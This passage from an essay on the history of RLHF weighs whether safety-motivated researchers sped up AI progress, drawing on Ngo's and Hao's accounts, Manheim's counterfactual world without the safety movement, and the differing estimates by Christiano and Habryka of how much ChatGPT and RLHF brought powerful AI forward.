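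Christiano thought the best case against people like him concerned language models rather than RLHF, because safety-motivated researchers had helped train those models. He found this charge more interesting to debate. It also matters for the timing of RLHF, since the method needed strong models to work on.

According to Ngo, Dario Amodei led the push from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and argued that stronger models would help safety research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model that could have a meaningful conversation with people about their values. Irving later moved to DeepMind and persuaded it to take large language models seriously. If Ngo is right, safety-motivated researchers made both dates in the formula above earlier, the date of the model and the date of the method.

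The Substack writer henryaj argued in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026) that RLHF had been essential to the technology that safety advocates feared. He conceded that nobody knows what would have happened without those advocates, but he doubted that anyone else was spending, or wanted to spend, millions of dollars on training language models. He also wrote that without RLHF these models only parrot their training text. That claim is too strong, because text-davinci-002 followed instructions without RLHF.

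Hao goes further in *Empire of AI*, which Ngo quotes. She argues that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, its ideology and Sam Altman's talent for raising money, could have produced the huge models and the race to build them. Ngo thinks Hao underestimates the effect of steadily cheaper computing. The technical foundations also came from ordinary research. Google researchers developed the transformer, the type of network behind GPT, while working on language processing. By Christiano's account, Radford's idea of first training it on a great deal of text was unrelated to safety.

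### A world without the safety movement

David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, tried to imagine the alternative in detail. In his scenario, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talks to Nick Bostrom or to the future founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and neither company comes to exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese labs develop AI more slowly and with less publicity:

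- In 2021 cloud companies begin renting out language models as one more business service. They see little point in paying for human preference data, because customers can always add a list of banned words.
- By 2023 businesses are using the models for customer support and sales, and pay to tune them to their own style.
- In 2026 academics report that RL from human preferences reduces customers' complaints, though it makes the staff who run the systems complacent. Companies sell the technique as "variance control".
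- By 2028 the models have caught up with fast forecasts for the real world, and hardly anyone has prepared for the danger.

RLHF also appears in Manheim's story, about four years after ChatGPT and under another name. He wrote the story to challenge the assumption that a world without safety advocates would have had more time to make AI safe, not to show that they had done no harm or that AI would have been safer without them. He argued that somebody would still have noticed that larger models work better, and that progress might then have been faster because it started later. He also said that a story is not evidence.

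One reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like the real one, with progress perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. The reader argued that philosophy courses and science fiction had already made thinking machines familiar, and that engineers would have wanted better chatbots anyway. Yudkowsky had introduced founders to funders, but many other people were looking for similar opportunities.

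Manheim answered that people rarely take such alternatives seriously and tend to treat technology as predetermined. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook, given their goals, would have concentrated on language models, and pointed out that investors had neglected solar power for a couple of decades. Another reader suggested that Replika, a company that makes chatbot companions, could have rediscovered large language models. Manheim replied that Replika's early networks did not scale well and the company soon switched to a model based on GPT-2.

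For the history of RLHF, the least convincing part of Manheim's scenario is the reluctance to pay for human judgments. Google and Microsoft lead in the scenario, and both already employed people to judge search results. Microsoft had trained networks on such judgments since 2005. A company with that experience would probably have tried training a language model that way if the model embarrassed its customers. The slow start is more plausible, since a model used in a back office has less need to be pleasant to talk to than a public chatbot.

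### How large the effect was

Christiano and Habryka both estimated the effect as how much sooner powerful AI would arrive, not how much later RLHF itself would have become standard, so their figures do not directly test the four claims.

Christiano wrote, in a footnote added long after the original post, that he would "wildly guess" his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period. This guess covers both RLHF and early language models. At 0.3%, four years of progress would arrive about four days early, which matches his estimate of perhaps a few days. He guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

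Habryka started from money. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had added something like $10 billion to investment in AI, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. When Christiano challenged the figure, Habryka explained how it could fit:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google.
2. Investment might vary by about 50% from year to year, and about half of that variation might depend on which products succeeded. This gives $50 billion to $125 billion.
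3. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the part that depended on products, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product in years.

Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment. Once he saw Habryka's total, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2% to 5%, and calculated that this would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into building powerful AI than most investment does, and multiplied its effect by roughly three to five. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

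| Estimate by | Effect of | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Perhaps a few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Probably 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

If RLHF accounted for half of Habryka's figure, its share would be four to eight weeks, roughly ten times Christiano's estimate for himself. Part of the difference is that Christiano was judging one person's work and Habryka the whole method. The rest is mostly because they disagree about how much to credit to RLHF and how soon someone else would have closed the gap between what language models could do and what the public knew. Christiano expected that to happen by the release of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.
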